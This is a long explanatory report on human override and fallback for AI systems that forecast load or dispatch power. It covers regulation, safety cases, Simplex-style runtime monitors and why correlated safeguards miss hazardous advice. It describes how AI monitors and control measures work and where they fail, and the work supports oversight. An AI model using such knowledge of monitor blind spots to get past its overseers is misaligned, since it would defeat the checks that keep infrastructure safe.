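cost of a needless override / (cost of a needless override + cost of a missed one)

Suppose a needless correction wastes $50,000 on idle plants, while leaving a low forecast alone would cost $950,000. A careful dispatcher will then correct the forecast whenever the chance that it is too low exceeds 5%, even though it is very probably right. This may help explain why California's dispatchers added megawatts so often. They would be blamed for a shortage, while the cost of extra capacity was spread over millions of bills.

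An override can also remove a dispatcher's later options. CAISO gives the example of a slow-starting plant scheduled to shut down between two runs for exactly the minimum time it must stay off. If a dispatcher blocks the shutdown for a few minutes to think it over, the plant can no longer shut down and restart in time for the second run, so it has to run through the gap. CAISO is considering a change that would make the shutdown binding and alert the dispatcher, who could still keep the plant on by giving a separate order.

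The most damaging mistake would be to stop necessary load shedding. A dispatcher who blocks a 1,000-megawatt cut because it looks like a false alarm could turn a local outage into a regional blackout. Engineers have ruled out this mistake with relays by not letting anyone block them.

### Final say and faster action

In a white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC holds that the operator should have the final say. The argument for this is strong when operators have time to think, because they may know about a storm, a repair crew or a faulty meter that is missing from the model's data, and because somebody has to answer for the decision.

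The argument for faster automatic action rests on how little time there is to respond. ERCOT says operators must respond quickly to changes that affect the grid's stability, and it wants machine learning to help them decide faster. Advice from a model can shorten diagnosis from five minutes to one, but it can't shorten the whole override to a second. A load-shedding controller like the one Huang and colleagues tested would be useless if a person had to approve each of its actions.

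These positions conflict only if "final say" means approving every action. When action is needed within a few minutes, operators can instead have the final say over the rules, by deciding whether to arm an automatic scheme, how much supply it may cut and when it must hand over to something simpler. This gives them less control, because the rules may not fit the emergency, but it is better than requiring approvals that nobody has time to give.

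### Gartner's "kill switch"

Gartner's *Misconfigured AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* (2026) predicts such a shutdown by 2028 and calls for a secure "kill-switch" that only authorised operators can use to stop the AI altogether. The consultancy's announcement gives no probability, data or method for the prediction. Gartner also says that modern power networks rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time, but most grid operators in the surveys cited by CSIS did not use AI for daily operations.

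Gartner gives the example of a predictive model that misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions. The override switch would be of limited use in that case. If the model can open breakers directly, customers will lose power before anyone reaches the switch, and by then it can only prevent further cuts. A cap on the size of each cut would limit the damage from the start. Gartner also recommends testing changes on a full-scale simulation of the system and being able to reverse them quickly. These measures seem more useful than the switch, because testing could catch a misplaced decimal before it reached the grid and a quick reversal could restore the settings that worked the day before.

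The announcement does not explain what should run the grid once an operator has pressed the switch. The answer depends on what the AI was doing:

- **Forecasting:** a simpler forecast, such as the load on a similar past day, can feed the same dispatch program.
- **Dispatch:** a conventional solver has to take over, with current data on every plant and line.
- **Emergency load shedding:** relays with fixed settings have to be armed already.

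Without a fallback, the plants would stay at their last instructed output while demand kept changing. If demand is rising by 3,000 megawatts an hour, the gap reaches 250 megawatts after five minutes and 1,500 after half an hour. Automatic controls can cover the gap from reserve for a while, but after half an hour a grid with 1,500 megawatts of reserve would have none left for a breakdown. Staff could phone instructions to the plants, but manual work may be far slower than the software it replaces, as it was in the 2023 UK air traffic failure.

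Conventional software can also fail. CAISO's *Market Update Meeting Minutes* (2026) describes how, from 6 July, the 15-minute market could not consistently finish its calculations on time because of excessive activity in its database. The minutes do not attribute this to a learned model, and CAISO used AI tools to help find the cause. But if a learned dispatch model and its fallback had both depended on that database, switching to the fallback would not have solved the problem.

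Switching from the learned forecast to the fallback can disturb the grid. Suppose the learned forecast is 30,000 megawatts and the fallback's is 31,500. If the switch takes effect all at once, the dispatch program will suddenly require another 1,500 megawatts, perhaps more than the plants can add in five minutes. Spreading the change over half an hour would require an increase of only 250 megawatts every five minutes. But if the learned forecast was in fact 1,500 megawatts too low, half an hour may be too long to wait, and the dispatcher will have to call on reserve while the plants catch up.

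## What regulators and official guidance ask for

Officials in the United States and Europe broadly agree that people should be able to override an AI system that helps to run infrastructure, and that a simpler backup should be ready to take over, but they have turned little of this into law. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that few guardrails have emerged to manage AI's most acute risks, which matter most in critical infrastructure. They also expect people to have fewer chances to step in as AI gradually replaces human labour.

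### The cyber agencies' joint guidance

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives the most detailed advice on override and fallback. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance is mainly about machine learning, language models and AI agents, but operators can also apply it to older statistical models.

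The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, meaning a person takes part in the decision. This is partly because an AI system may respond too slowly for the equipment it controls, and because problems can escalate before staff notice them. The agencies are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they can invent plausible but false information.

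This advice, if applied strictly, would rule out a learned load-shedding controller, because it has to act before anyone can respond. The agencies also suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to bring in a person at predefined points, which could work for dispatch.

Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when a model's performance falls too low. The agencies do not suggest any values, and operators have to weigh speed against false alarms. Suppose the load is 100,000 megawatts and a forecast's error grows by one percentage point every five minutes. A rule that switches to the fallback at the first reading above 3% acts after 20 minutes, when the error is 4,000 megawatts, but a single bad meter reading could trigger it. A rule that waits for three such readings in a row acts after 30 minutes, when the error is 6,000 megawatts.

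To keep attackers out, the agencies prefer one-way data flows, in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system and the AI has no permanent connection back in. An attacker who takes over the AI then can't use it to reach the switches. This suits a forecast that dispatchers read on a separate screen. It is harder to arrange for a forecast like PJM's, which has to get back in to reach the dispatch program. An operator could allow only the forecast through and reject any value outside a plausible range.

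The agencies warn that adding AI to a control system "inevitably generates new failure states". They want operators' emergency plans to cover these states and explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff also need to keep their manual skills and know what to do when the AI's output is invalid.

Some equipment now comes with AI built in, and operators may depend on the manufacturer to turn it off. The agencies advise operators to negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features, and to ask whether the equipment can work without a constant internet connection. This advice is among the most practical in the guidance because operators can't override features they don't know about or can't turn off.

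Operators should also compare how many false alarms a system raises with how many real events it detects, a test that the detector with 88 false alarms a year would fail.

The guidance includes a worked example about a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The system is meant to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and it may use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth. The example sets no target for how quickly staff could take over from the AI, and it requires only that false alarms be "rare".

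All of the guidance is voluntary. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards are mostly written for office and business computing, so an operator that wants a detailed technical standard for control systems has few to choose from.

### NIST's unfinished profile

The US standards agency NIST has started work on more specific advice, also voluntary. In April 2026 it announced a critical-infrastructure version, or profile, of its general framework for managing AI risks. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) sets out what the profile should cover, including fail-safe operation and graceful degradation, in which a system loses performance gradually instead of failing all at once.

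Graceful degradation can make an override harder, because staff may not notice a slow decline. Sheh and Stanley partly address this with their example of an AI system that degrades "transparently" and alerts its human supervisors. The concept note does not specify how soon the alert should come or how much time supervisors should have to respond.

The profile is also meant to address the need for deterministic behaviour, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output. A trained forecasting model can meet this requirement until somebody retrains it. ERCOT retrains its battery and flexible-load models every day, so Tuesday's model may give a different answer from Monday's for the same inputs. If an operator retrains a model daily but tests its override once a year, the test covers only that day's model.

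NIST does not seem to have published a draft of the profile yet. Its *Concept Note* page invites companies and researchers to join a group that will comment on the work. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's overview page on AI, still listed the concept note at its last update on 30 September 2026.

### The EU's stop button

The European Union's AI Act goes further, because it makes human override a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the developer has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

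- understand its limits and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

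Stopping a dispatch model is safe only if a fallback takes over, as with Gartner's kill switch. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but does not require them in every case.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not include railways or aviation. For products in those sectors, the Act relies mainly on existing sector laws, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

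These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has delayed them. Rules for AI in critical infrastructure will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products from 2 August 2028. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the core requirements have not changed.

The delay may have effects that last beyond the new deadline. Mondaq reports that the rules will cover a system already in service before the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A utility that installs a learned controller in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never have to meet Article 14.

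### Is a load forecaster a safety component?

The first legal question for a European grid operator is whether its load forecaster is a safety component. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A forecaster could meet that definition, because if it predicts far too little demand on a freezing night, the operator may start too few plants and have to cut off homes.

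The Act's preamble, however, suggests that demand forecasting is not a safety component. It describes safety components in infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, people or property, but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A grid can't operate without some forecast of demand, and a bad forecast does harm only indirectly, through decisions about which plants to run and how much reserve to hold.

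*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald's account of the European Commission's draft guidelines, describes "a narrow gateway" into the high-risk category. A system must be intended for use as a safety component and meet further conditions.

An ordinary load forecaster is therefore probably outside the category. A learned controller that sheds load to stop a frequency collapse is probably inside it, because protecting the grid is its whole purpose. A dispatch model is harder to place. Its purpose is to find the cheapest mix of plants, which suggests it is outside, but a model that ignores line limits could overload equipment within minutes.

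Oddly, the Act would regulate learned load-shedding controllers, which exist only in simulation, more strictly than load forecasters, which are already in daily use. A reasonable argument for this is that staff have more time to correct a day-ahead forecast, but the argument is weaker for forecasts that feed directly into five-minute dispatch.

The classification can also change with use. If an operator lets an ordinary forecaster's output trigger load shedding automatically, the system could become high-risk. The operator would then take on the developer's legal duties under Article 25.

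Article 6(3) exempts from the main rules some systems on the high-risk list that do not pose a significant risk, such as those that only carry out a preparatory task. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the developer decides whether the exemption applies, but must record its reasons before the system goes into service and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule the decision and fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

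A system that profiles people can't use this exemption. Forecasting a whole region's load would not normally count as profiling, but a demand-response model might if it used smart meter data to predict how each household would behave.

The Commission published the draft in May 2026 and accepted comments until 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*. The Commission could settle much of the uncertainty by naming load forecasting and dispatch in the final version and giving its reasons for each.

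### American states and Britain

As introduced in 2025, Montana's Senate Bill 212, the Right to Compute Act, would have required operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The final law requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator writes after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

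The phrase "a reasonable time" was vague, but it would have made operators think about how long an override takes. Under the final text, a utility could comply without testing whether staff can run the grid without the AI. Because the text refers to NIST's framework, the infrastructure profile could eventually influence what counts as a reasonable policy in Montana.

California's Senate Bill 896 of 2024 directs state emergency officials to analyse the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure, but it does not require utilities to have a human override.

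Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. Ofgem asks companies to match their governance and human oversight to the risk of each use. The guidance supplements existing energy regulation without adding new legal duties. This approach is flexible, but it leaves each company to decide how much oversight is enough.

British officials also lack a clear picture of how much infrastructure companies depend on AI. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK's AI Security Institute to develop indicators of how much AI a sector uses, what could make it fragile, and how well companies are prepared to recover from a failure. No method for monitoring these things is widely adopted yet.

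### Idaho's ranking of AI uses

Matching oversight to risk requires a way to rank the risks. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has published one for electric utilities. Its *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) rates common uses of AI by what could happen if the system failed and by how mature the technology is. The table shows some of these ratings.

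| Use of AI | Consequence of failure | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | Low | Ready now |
| Forecasting load, generation and weather | Moderate | Ready now |
| Controlling customers' devices to reduce peak demand | Moderate | Ready now |
| Dispatching solar panels, batteries and other small resources | High | Ready now |
| Managing outages and restoring power | High | Emerging |
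| Autonomous control of the grid | Highest | Future |

Jones and colleagues rate forecasting as moderate because staff have hours or a day to review the results and the forecaster does not control equipment. That is fair for day-ahead forecasts, but their description of this use also includes forecasts only minutes ahead that support real-time dispatch, which staff have much less time to check. A utility would do better to rate the two kinds separately.

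The workbook also helps a utility score its own system. Staff give the system 0 to 5 points in each of nine categories, such as safety, loss of supply, outage duration and cost, and add up the points. A total of 0 to 15 is low risk, 16 to 30 is medium and 31 to 45 is high. Medium and high scores require deeper analysis.

Adding up the points can hide a serious danger. A system whose failure could kill people and leave a large area without power for days would score 5 each for safety, loss of supply and outage duration. If it scored nothing elsewhere, its total would be 15, which is low risk. The total would probably be higher, because a real blackout would also cost money and damage the utility's reputation, but a safety rating shouldn't depend on that. A simple remedy would be to require the deeper analysis for any system that scores 5 for safety, whatever its total.

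The workbook's questions about override are more useful than its scores. They include whether operators can take control "seamlessly", what a safe state means for the system, and how quickly staff would notice a problem. Jones and colleagues suggest that a failing system might return to cautious, rule-based operation instead of stopping completely, which suits a power grid better than the AI Act's stop button. The workbook distinguishes between failures that leave a system unavailable, inaccurate or too slow. A utility needs a different plan for each, because a wrong forecast may look normal, unlike a missing one.

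Jones and colleagues stress that their questions are not a compliance checklist, and no utility has to answer them.

### No time limit for an override

The main instruments differ in legal force, but all of them leave out the numbers that would show whether an override works.

| Instrument | Legally binding? | Override and fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Joint cyber-agency guidance | No | A human in the loop for active control, and thresholds for returning to non-AI systems |
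| NIST's concept note | No | Plans to cover graceful degradation and fail-safe operation |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 | People can override an output and stop the system in a safe state |
| Montana's Senate Bill 212 | Yes | A risk management policy, with no specific duty to provide an override |
| Ofgem's guidance | No | Human oversight in proportion to the risk |
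| Idaho's workbook | No | Questions about manual control and safe states |

None of these documents sets a maximum time for an override, a minimum number of tests a year or an acceptable failure rate. NERC's white paper, which gives the operator the final say, is only advice. The AI Act comes closest on reliability, because it requires developers to test high-risk systems against thresholds set in advance, but the developers choose those thresholds. If a high-risk system seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the Act requires the developer to tell the authorities within two days of finding out.

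Regulators already set time limits for other failures. NERC's mandatory standard EOP-008 covers the loss of a whole control centre, for example in a fire. The grid operator must have its backup fully working within two hours. It must also test the plan every year, measuring how long the switch takes and running on the backup for at least two hours. The standard does not cover turning off a learned model while the control centre is still working.

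The two-hour limit might be fast enough for a day-ahead forecast, but in two hours a faulty five-minute dispatch model would send out 24 sets of instructions. No single limit would suit every use of AI on a grid, let alone every kind of infrastructure. Rather than copy the two-hour limit, a regulator could require each operator to set a limit for each system, justify it by how quickly a mistake would cause harm, and report the results of regular tests. The operator would then have to measure how long its staff take to override the system.

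## Building the safety case for human override

An operator that sets its own time limit for an override also has to show that staff can meet the limit and that meeting it keeps the grid safe. Engineers in other dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting.

### What a safety case contains

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the safety case to 1965, when Britain formally introduced it for the nuclear industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For an override, the objective might be that dispatchers reject dangerous advice in time, and the evidence might be 29 drills in which all of them did so. The scope might be one control room and one version of the model. The argument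 has to explain why success in a drill is a reason to expect success in a real emergency, when dispatchers are busy and nobody has told them to look for a mistake.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. They put the main claim at the top and break it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a test result or a calculation to support it. They also write down the assumptions behind each claim, because the argument fails if an assumption is false.

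People who write a safety case usually want the system to go ahead, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends deliberately searching for "defeaters", reasons the argument could be wrong, and recording how the team answered each one. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise used to rubber-stamp a decision. They also stress that engineers should begin the case when development starts and keep it up to date until the system is retired.

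Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, adapt the method to learned models. Their process, called AMLAS, has six stages. For a load forecaster, the team would:

1. describe what the forecaster does on this grid and how its mistakes could cause harm
2. turn the grid's safety needs into requirements for the model, such as a limit on how often it may under-forecast by more than 1,500 megawatts
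3. show that the data includes enough severe weather and marks the hours distorted by power cuts
4. justify the choice of model and how they trained it
5. test the model on data it has not seen
6. check that it still meets the requirements once it is connected to the control room's other systems.

The second stage matters because a low average error would be the wrong requirement. Liu and colleagues found that an accurate dispatch model can still break a grid's limits. AMLAS is mainly for models that developers train once and then deploy, so a forecaster that retrains every day would also need automatic tests that each new version must pass before dispatchers see its output.

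### Published cases for rail and air traffic

There seems to be no published safety case for a learned model that forecasts load or dispatches power, although utilities may have private ones. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* reports that the developers of GridOptions, the tool that offers operators plans for relieving overloaded lines, still describe a comprehensive risk assessment as a first step.

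Railway engineers have gone further in the German research project safe.trAIn, which set out to build a safety case for a driverless regional train. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through the safety argument for one of the train's components, a model that marks which parts of a camera image show the track.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) presents part of a case for a simulation of British airspace that researchers use to train and test AI air traffic controllers. The case's main claim is that the simulation is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses, not that any AI controller is safe. Keane and colleagues say they have not yet proved the simulation is good enough, and describe their work as a map of the evidence they still need. Publishing it now is useful because outsiders can point out what is missing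 before anyone relies on the simulation.

### A worked case: a forecaster that recommends curtailment

Suppose a grid operator uses a learned model that forecasts load for the next two hours and updates the forecast every five minutes. If the model predicts a reserve shortage, it recommends curtailing up to 1,500 megawatts of load from large customers, who have 30 minutes to respond. A dispatcher must approve each order.

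The model's advice can be hazardous in two ways. It can recommend an unnecessary cut, or it can forecast too little demand and recommend no cut when the grid is about to run short. In the second case the dispatcher has no recommendation to reject, so overriding the model means ordering a cut that it did not recommend.

The main claim of the safety case is that hazardous advice will get past the control room's safeguards less than once in 10,000 hours (about 14 months). A regulator might well want a stricter target, but this one is already difficult to prove. The main claim depends on five smaller ones.

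| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The control room detects hazardous advice | Replays of past storms and deliberately corrupted data | The monitor reads the same faulty meter as the model |
| The dispatcher has time to act | Timed drills with a normal emergency workload | Signs of trouble appear less than 40 minutes before a shortage |
| The override works when the AI or its network fails | Tests in which staff disconnect the server and the network | The override runs on the server that failed |
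| The fallback can carry the load | Whole shifts on the fallback, some at peak demand | The fallback needs more reserve than the grid has |
| The override cannot cause a dangerous cut | Tests of the override in every operating state | Software treats a missing number as zero |

Detection is harder when a model gets slightly worse than when it fails badly. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) describes a simulation of a monitor that counts an AI system's failures and switches to a fallback when there are too many. When the failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor raised the alarm every time, after 55 tasks on average. When the rate rose only to 8%, the monitor raised the alarm in 45% of runs, after 490 tasks on average. At one recommendation every five minutes, these delays would be about 4.5 and 41 hours. A monitor would also have to wait up to two hours to learn whether each forecast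 was right.

Counting failures can show that a model needs repair, but it is too slow to catch a single dangerous forecast. The monitor also has to check the inputs and compare the forecast with a simpler one. A monitor that is too sensitive will raise false alarms and add to the dispatchers' workload. *Assured autonomy* (2025) treats monitoring and fallback as part of a system's design, so the team should decide how sensitive the monitor should be before the forecaster goes into use.

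The 40 minutes in the table is the sum of the ten-minute override in the earlier example and the customers' 30 minutes. Drill reports should include the slowest times as well as the average. If crews take eight minutes in each of ten drills and 50 minutes in the eleventh, the average is still under 12 minutes, but the eleventh crew would have acted too late.

For the third claim, staff need to test what happens when the output freezes, as well as when the server fails. If the network fails while the screen keeps showing "no curtailment needed", a dispatcher may believe it for an hour. Each recommendation should disappear after about ten minutes unless a new one replaces it. The control for ordering or cancelling a curtailment should use separate equipment and a separate login.

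The fallback might be a forecast from similar past days combined with a larger reserve. Suppose the operator needs 1,200 megawatts of reserve to cover the learned model's errors and 2,000 to cover the fallback's. Switching to the fallback requires another 800 megawatts at once, and on a very hot evening the grid may not have it. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) proposes a fuller fallback for power systems, with conventional dispatch, rotating curtailments and exemptions for customers such as clinics. It also proposes that operators test the fallback in drills and simulations before using it.

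The fifth claim is easy to overlook. If the model has already curtailed 1,500 megawatts and the override cancels every order at once, the load could jump by that much while the grid is still short. The override should leave existing orders in place and let the dispatcher lift them in stages. Switching off the forecaster could also trigger a recommendation for the largest possible cut if the software treats a missing reserve figure as zero. The limits on cut-offs described earlier would contain some of these mistakes, but the team should still test for them.

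### A monitor that hands over to a simpler system

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that testing before use cannot guarantee that a learned system will meet only conditions its designers anticipated. A design called Simplex, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, adds protection while the system is running. A learned controller normally runs the system, but a runtime monitor hands control to a simpler controller, whose behaviour engineers have verified, before the system reaches a state from which it could not recover.

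The timing of the handover is the most important part. Suppose a grid's reserve must never fall below 1,000 megawatts. The monitor checks every five minutes, and the fallback's curtailment orders take 30 minutes to work. If reserve can fall by at most 20 megawatts a minute, it could drop by 700 megawatts between one check and the moment when relief arrives:

20 × (5 + 30) = 700

The monitor therefore has to hand over whenever reserve is below 1,700 megawatts. If reserve is exactly 1,700, it does nothing. Five minutes later reserve may have fallen to 1,600, so it hands over, and reserve reaches 1,000 just as the curtailment takes effect.

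This guarantee holds however bad the learned model is, so nobody has to understand the model to trust the limit. But it depends on the reserve figure being correct, customers responding within 30 minutes, and the curtailment being large enough to stop the fall. If reserve falls by 30 megawatts a minute instead of 20, it will drop by 1,050 megawatts and end up 350 below the minimum. The guarantee also covers only reserve shortfalls. A false alarm at 1,650 megawatts would make the fallback curtail customers needlessly, so the operator needs a separate limit on such cuts.

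For more complicated systems, engineers can use a mathematical proof. Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, applied one to a microgrid, a small local power network, whose learned controller was a neural network. They used a function called a barrier certificate, which separates safe states from dangerous ones, to prove that the system never crosses from safe to dangerous while the simple controller is in charge. They derived the rule for switching controllers from the same function. The microgrid stayed safe even when the neural network was under attack. The proof relies on equations that describe the microgrid correctly, which are much harder to write for a grid with thousands of plants and millions of customers.

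### Recent tests on simulated grids

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, tested a monitor on a simulated local network with 907 buses. A learned controller set the output of generators and batteries. Several other neural networks estimated how well each action would turn out, and if their estimates differed too much, a conventional optimiser took over. Zhang chose the threshold using simulated cases in which the learned controller was known to perform badly.

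With a threshold that would miss 10% of those cases, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the test episodes. In the critical cases, this removed 94.0% of the learned controller's excess cost from broken limits, relative to a reference controller. With a threshold that would miss 20%, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess.

The monitor helped, but at the cautious setting the learned controller operated only about a quarter of the time. Many of the tests used deliberately unusual conditions, so the optimiser would presumably take over less often on an ordinary day. The monitor was much better at detecting unfamiliar conditions than at estimating how harmful they were, and the correlation between its score and the excess cost was only 0.46. Its networks had learned from the same simulated experience as the controller, so they could all agree on a bad action.

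The system in *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* uses two physics-based checks instead. One estimates the flow on every line after the proposed change, and the other predicts how far the frequency will fall. If either finds a problem, conventional control takes over. On a simulated 140-bus grid, this happened in 0.78% of steps under the conditions the learned controller had trained for. The same grid should be easier to control with its original, larger amount of spinning machinery. In that case, however, conventional control took over in 99.9% of steps, so the learned controller contributed almost nothing, although the checks worked as intended.

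That test has several gaps. The simulator balanced supply and demand at every step, so the frequency stayed near normal whichever controller was in use. The second check treats all the generators as one machine, so it can't detect power swinging back and forth between regions. Of 20 tests with a line out of service, 19 produced no result because the simulator could not solve them.

A monitor can also find the problem too late. In the 14-bus test described earlier, a shield kept an ordinary learned controller running about three times as long after a line failed. But according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, the load on the busiest line still peaked at an average of 14% over its limit. The shield rejected actions that would overload a line, but after the failure it may have had no good action left. Operators should therefore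 test whether the fallback can recover from the states in which it is likely to take over, not only from a healthy grid.

### When two safeguards miss the same mistake

The worked case has two safeguards, a monitor and a dispatcher. Hazardous advice gets through only if both miss it:

rate of missed hazards = rate of hazardous advice × chance that the monitor misses it × chance that the dispatcher then misses it too

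Suppose the model gives hazardous advice once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and the dispatcher each miss 10% of it. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1% of the hazardous advice gets past both of them, which is once in 100,000 hours, or about once in 11 years. This easily meets the target of less than once in 10,000 hours.

But the monitor's and the dispatcher's mistakes are probably related. Suppose 10% of the hazardous advice comes from faulty meters that also feed the monitor and the dispatcher's screen. The monitor and the dispatcher catch nearly all the other hazardous advice, but they nearly always miss these cases because every number they receive looks normal.

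| Cause of hazardous advice | Share of cases | Monitor misses | Dispatcher misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty shared data | 10% | 91% | 91% | 82.8% |
| Anything else | 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 100% | 10% | 10% | 8.3% |

Each safeguard still misses 10% of hazardous advice overall, so testing each one separately would give the same results as before. But hazardous advice now gets through about once in 12,000 hours, eight times the rate calculated by simple multiplication. The system barely meets its target and would miss it if the model gave hazardous advice 25% more often.

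Dispatchers can also depend directly on the monitor. If they relax because no alarm has sounded, as FirstEnergy's staff did in 2003, they will miss more of the cases the monitor missed.

The best remedy is to give the safeguards different information. *GURU* reports that in nuclear power stations, where engineers have used digital controls for years, the main worry about shared failures is that every copy of the software will contain the same fault. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different methods or sensors for the same reason.

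In the example, suppose the monitor gets its own meters and misses only 1% of cases from either cause. Both safeguards then fail together on 0.1% of hazardous advice, or one case in a million hours. This is a far larger improvement than the operator could get by retraining dispatchers who still see bad data.

Operators can measure this dependence in drills with mistakes they know the monitor misses. A dispatcher who catches 90% of ordinary errors may catch very few of these, and that lower catch rate is the one to use in the multiplication.

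### Why 30,000 hours without a failure

The operator could instead try to prove the target by running the whole system, including its safeguards, and waiting for failures. If failures occur at a steady average rate, the chance of seeing none in T hours is:

e^(−rate × T)

To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 hours, the operator needs a run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without a failure:

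T = 10,000 × ln(20) ≈ 30,000 hours

That is about three years and five months of continuous operation. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,400 hours, or nearly five and a half years. The operator also can't retrain the model during that time.

Even 30,000 quiet hours may provide little evidence about how a model performs in dangerous weather. *Conformance as a Distribution* gives an example of how a test can miss a rare problem. Suppose severe cold makes up 1% of cases, and a model fails in 15% of those but only 2% of the others. A random check of 400 cases would still approve the model about 85% of the time, because it would include only about four cold cases. An auditor who wanted a guarantee for the cold cases would need to check 312 of them, and finding that many by random sampling would take about 31,200 cases.

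Some engineers use Bayesian statistics to combine test results with what they already believe about a system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, it estimates the failure probability as 1 / (n + 2), so 30,000 hours without a failure, counted as separate tests, give about 1 in 30,000. The paper describes this starting point as generally conservative.

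*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) disagrees, warning that the same starting point can be dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent, because it adds unjustified assumptions. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) consider a range of starting beliefs and calculate the worst result any of them would give. This seems better for a safety case because reviewers don't have to accept one particular guess about a model that nobody fully understands.

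### What simulation and drills can add

A computer could simulate 30,000 hours in a few days, but those hours would be weaker evidence than real ones. Three years of records cover only about 26,300 hours and perhaps one severe winter storm. An engineer who replays that storm 1,000 times with small changes learns much more about that storm than about the next one. The simulator also can't include a fault that nobody has thought of.

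Simulation is more useful for estimating how often a system fails under a particular condition. Suppose hazardous advice gets past both safeguards in 2% of simulated storm hours, and weather records show about 20 storm hours a year. Storms alone would then cause about 0.4 failures a year, almost half of the 0.88 that the target allows. Improving the model's performance in storms would therefore matter more than another year of tests in mild weather.

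The operator can also run the model in the control room without letting anyone act on its advice. This adds hours of testing on real data at almost no risk. It shows how often the model and monitor would have been wrong, but not whether a dispatcher would have noticed the errors.

Only drills can test the dispatcher, and they support only modest claims. If a dispatcher misses 10% of hazardous advice, the chance of 29 successes in a row is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. So 29 drills without a failure give 95% confidence that dispatchers catch at least 90%. To show that they catch 99%, the operator would need 299 drills without a failure. With six crews that each do four drills a year, 29 drills take about 15 months and 299 take more than 12 years. Reviewers should therefore be suspicious of a safety case that assumes 99%.

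Even these figures are reliable only if drills are like real emergencies. Dispatchers who know they are in a drill expect something to go wrong, and may check the model's advice more carefully than usual. Adding unannounced mistakes to the model's advice in longer simulator sessions would give a fairer result, provided the operator also counts how often crews reject good advice.

### Is the human there to take the blame?

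A company might name a human as the safeguard mainly so that someone else takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a company buys a forecasting system it can't fully verify. Its written procedures give the dispatcher the final decision, but the dispatcher has only two minutes and one number on a screen to make it. If the system cuts off a factory for no reason, the records will show that the dispatcher approved the order.

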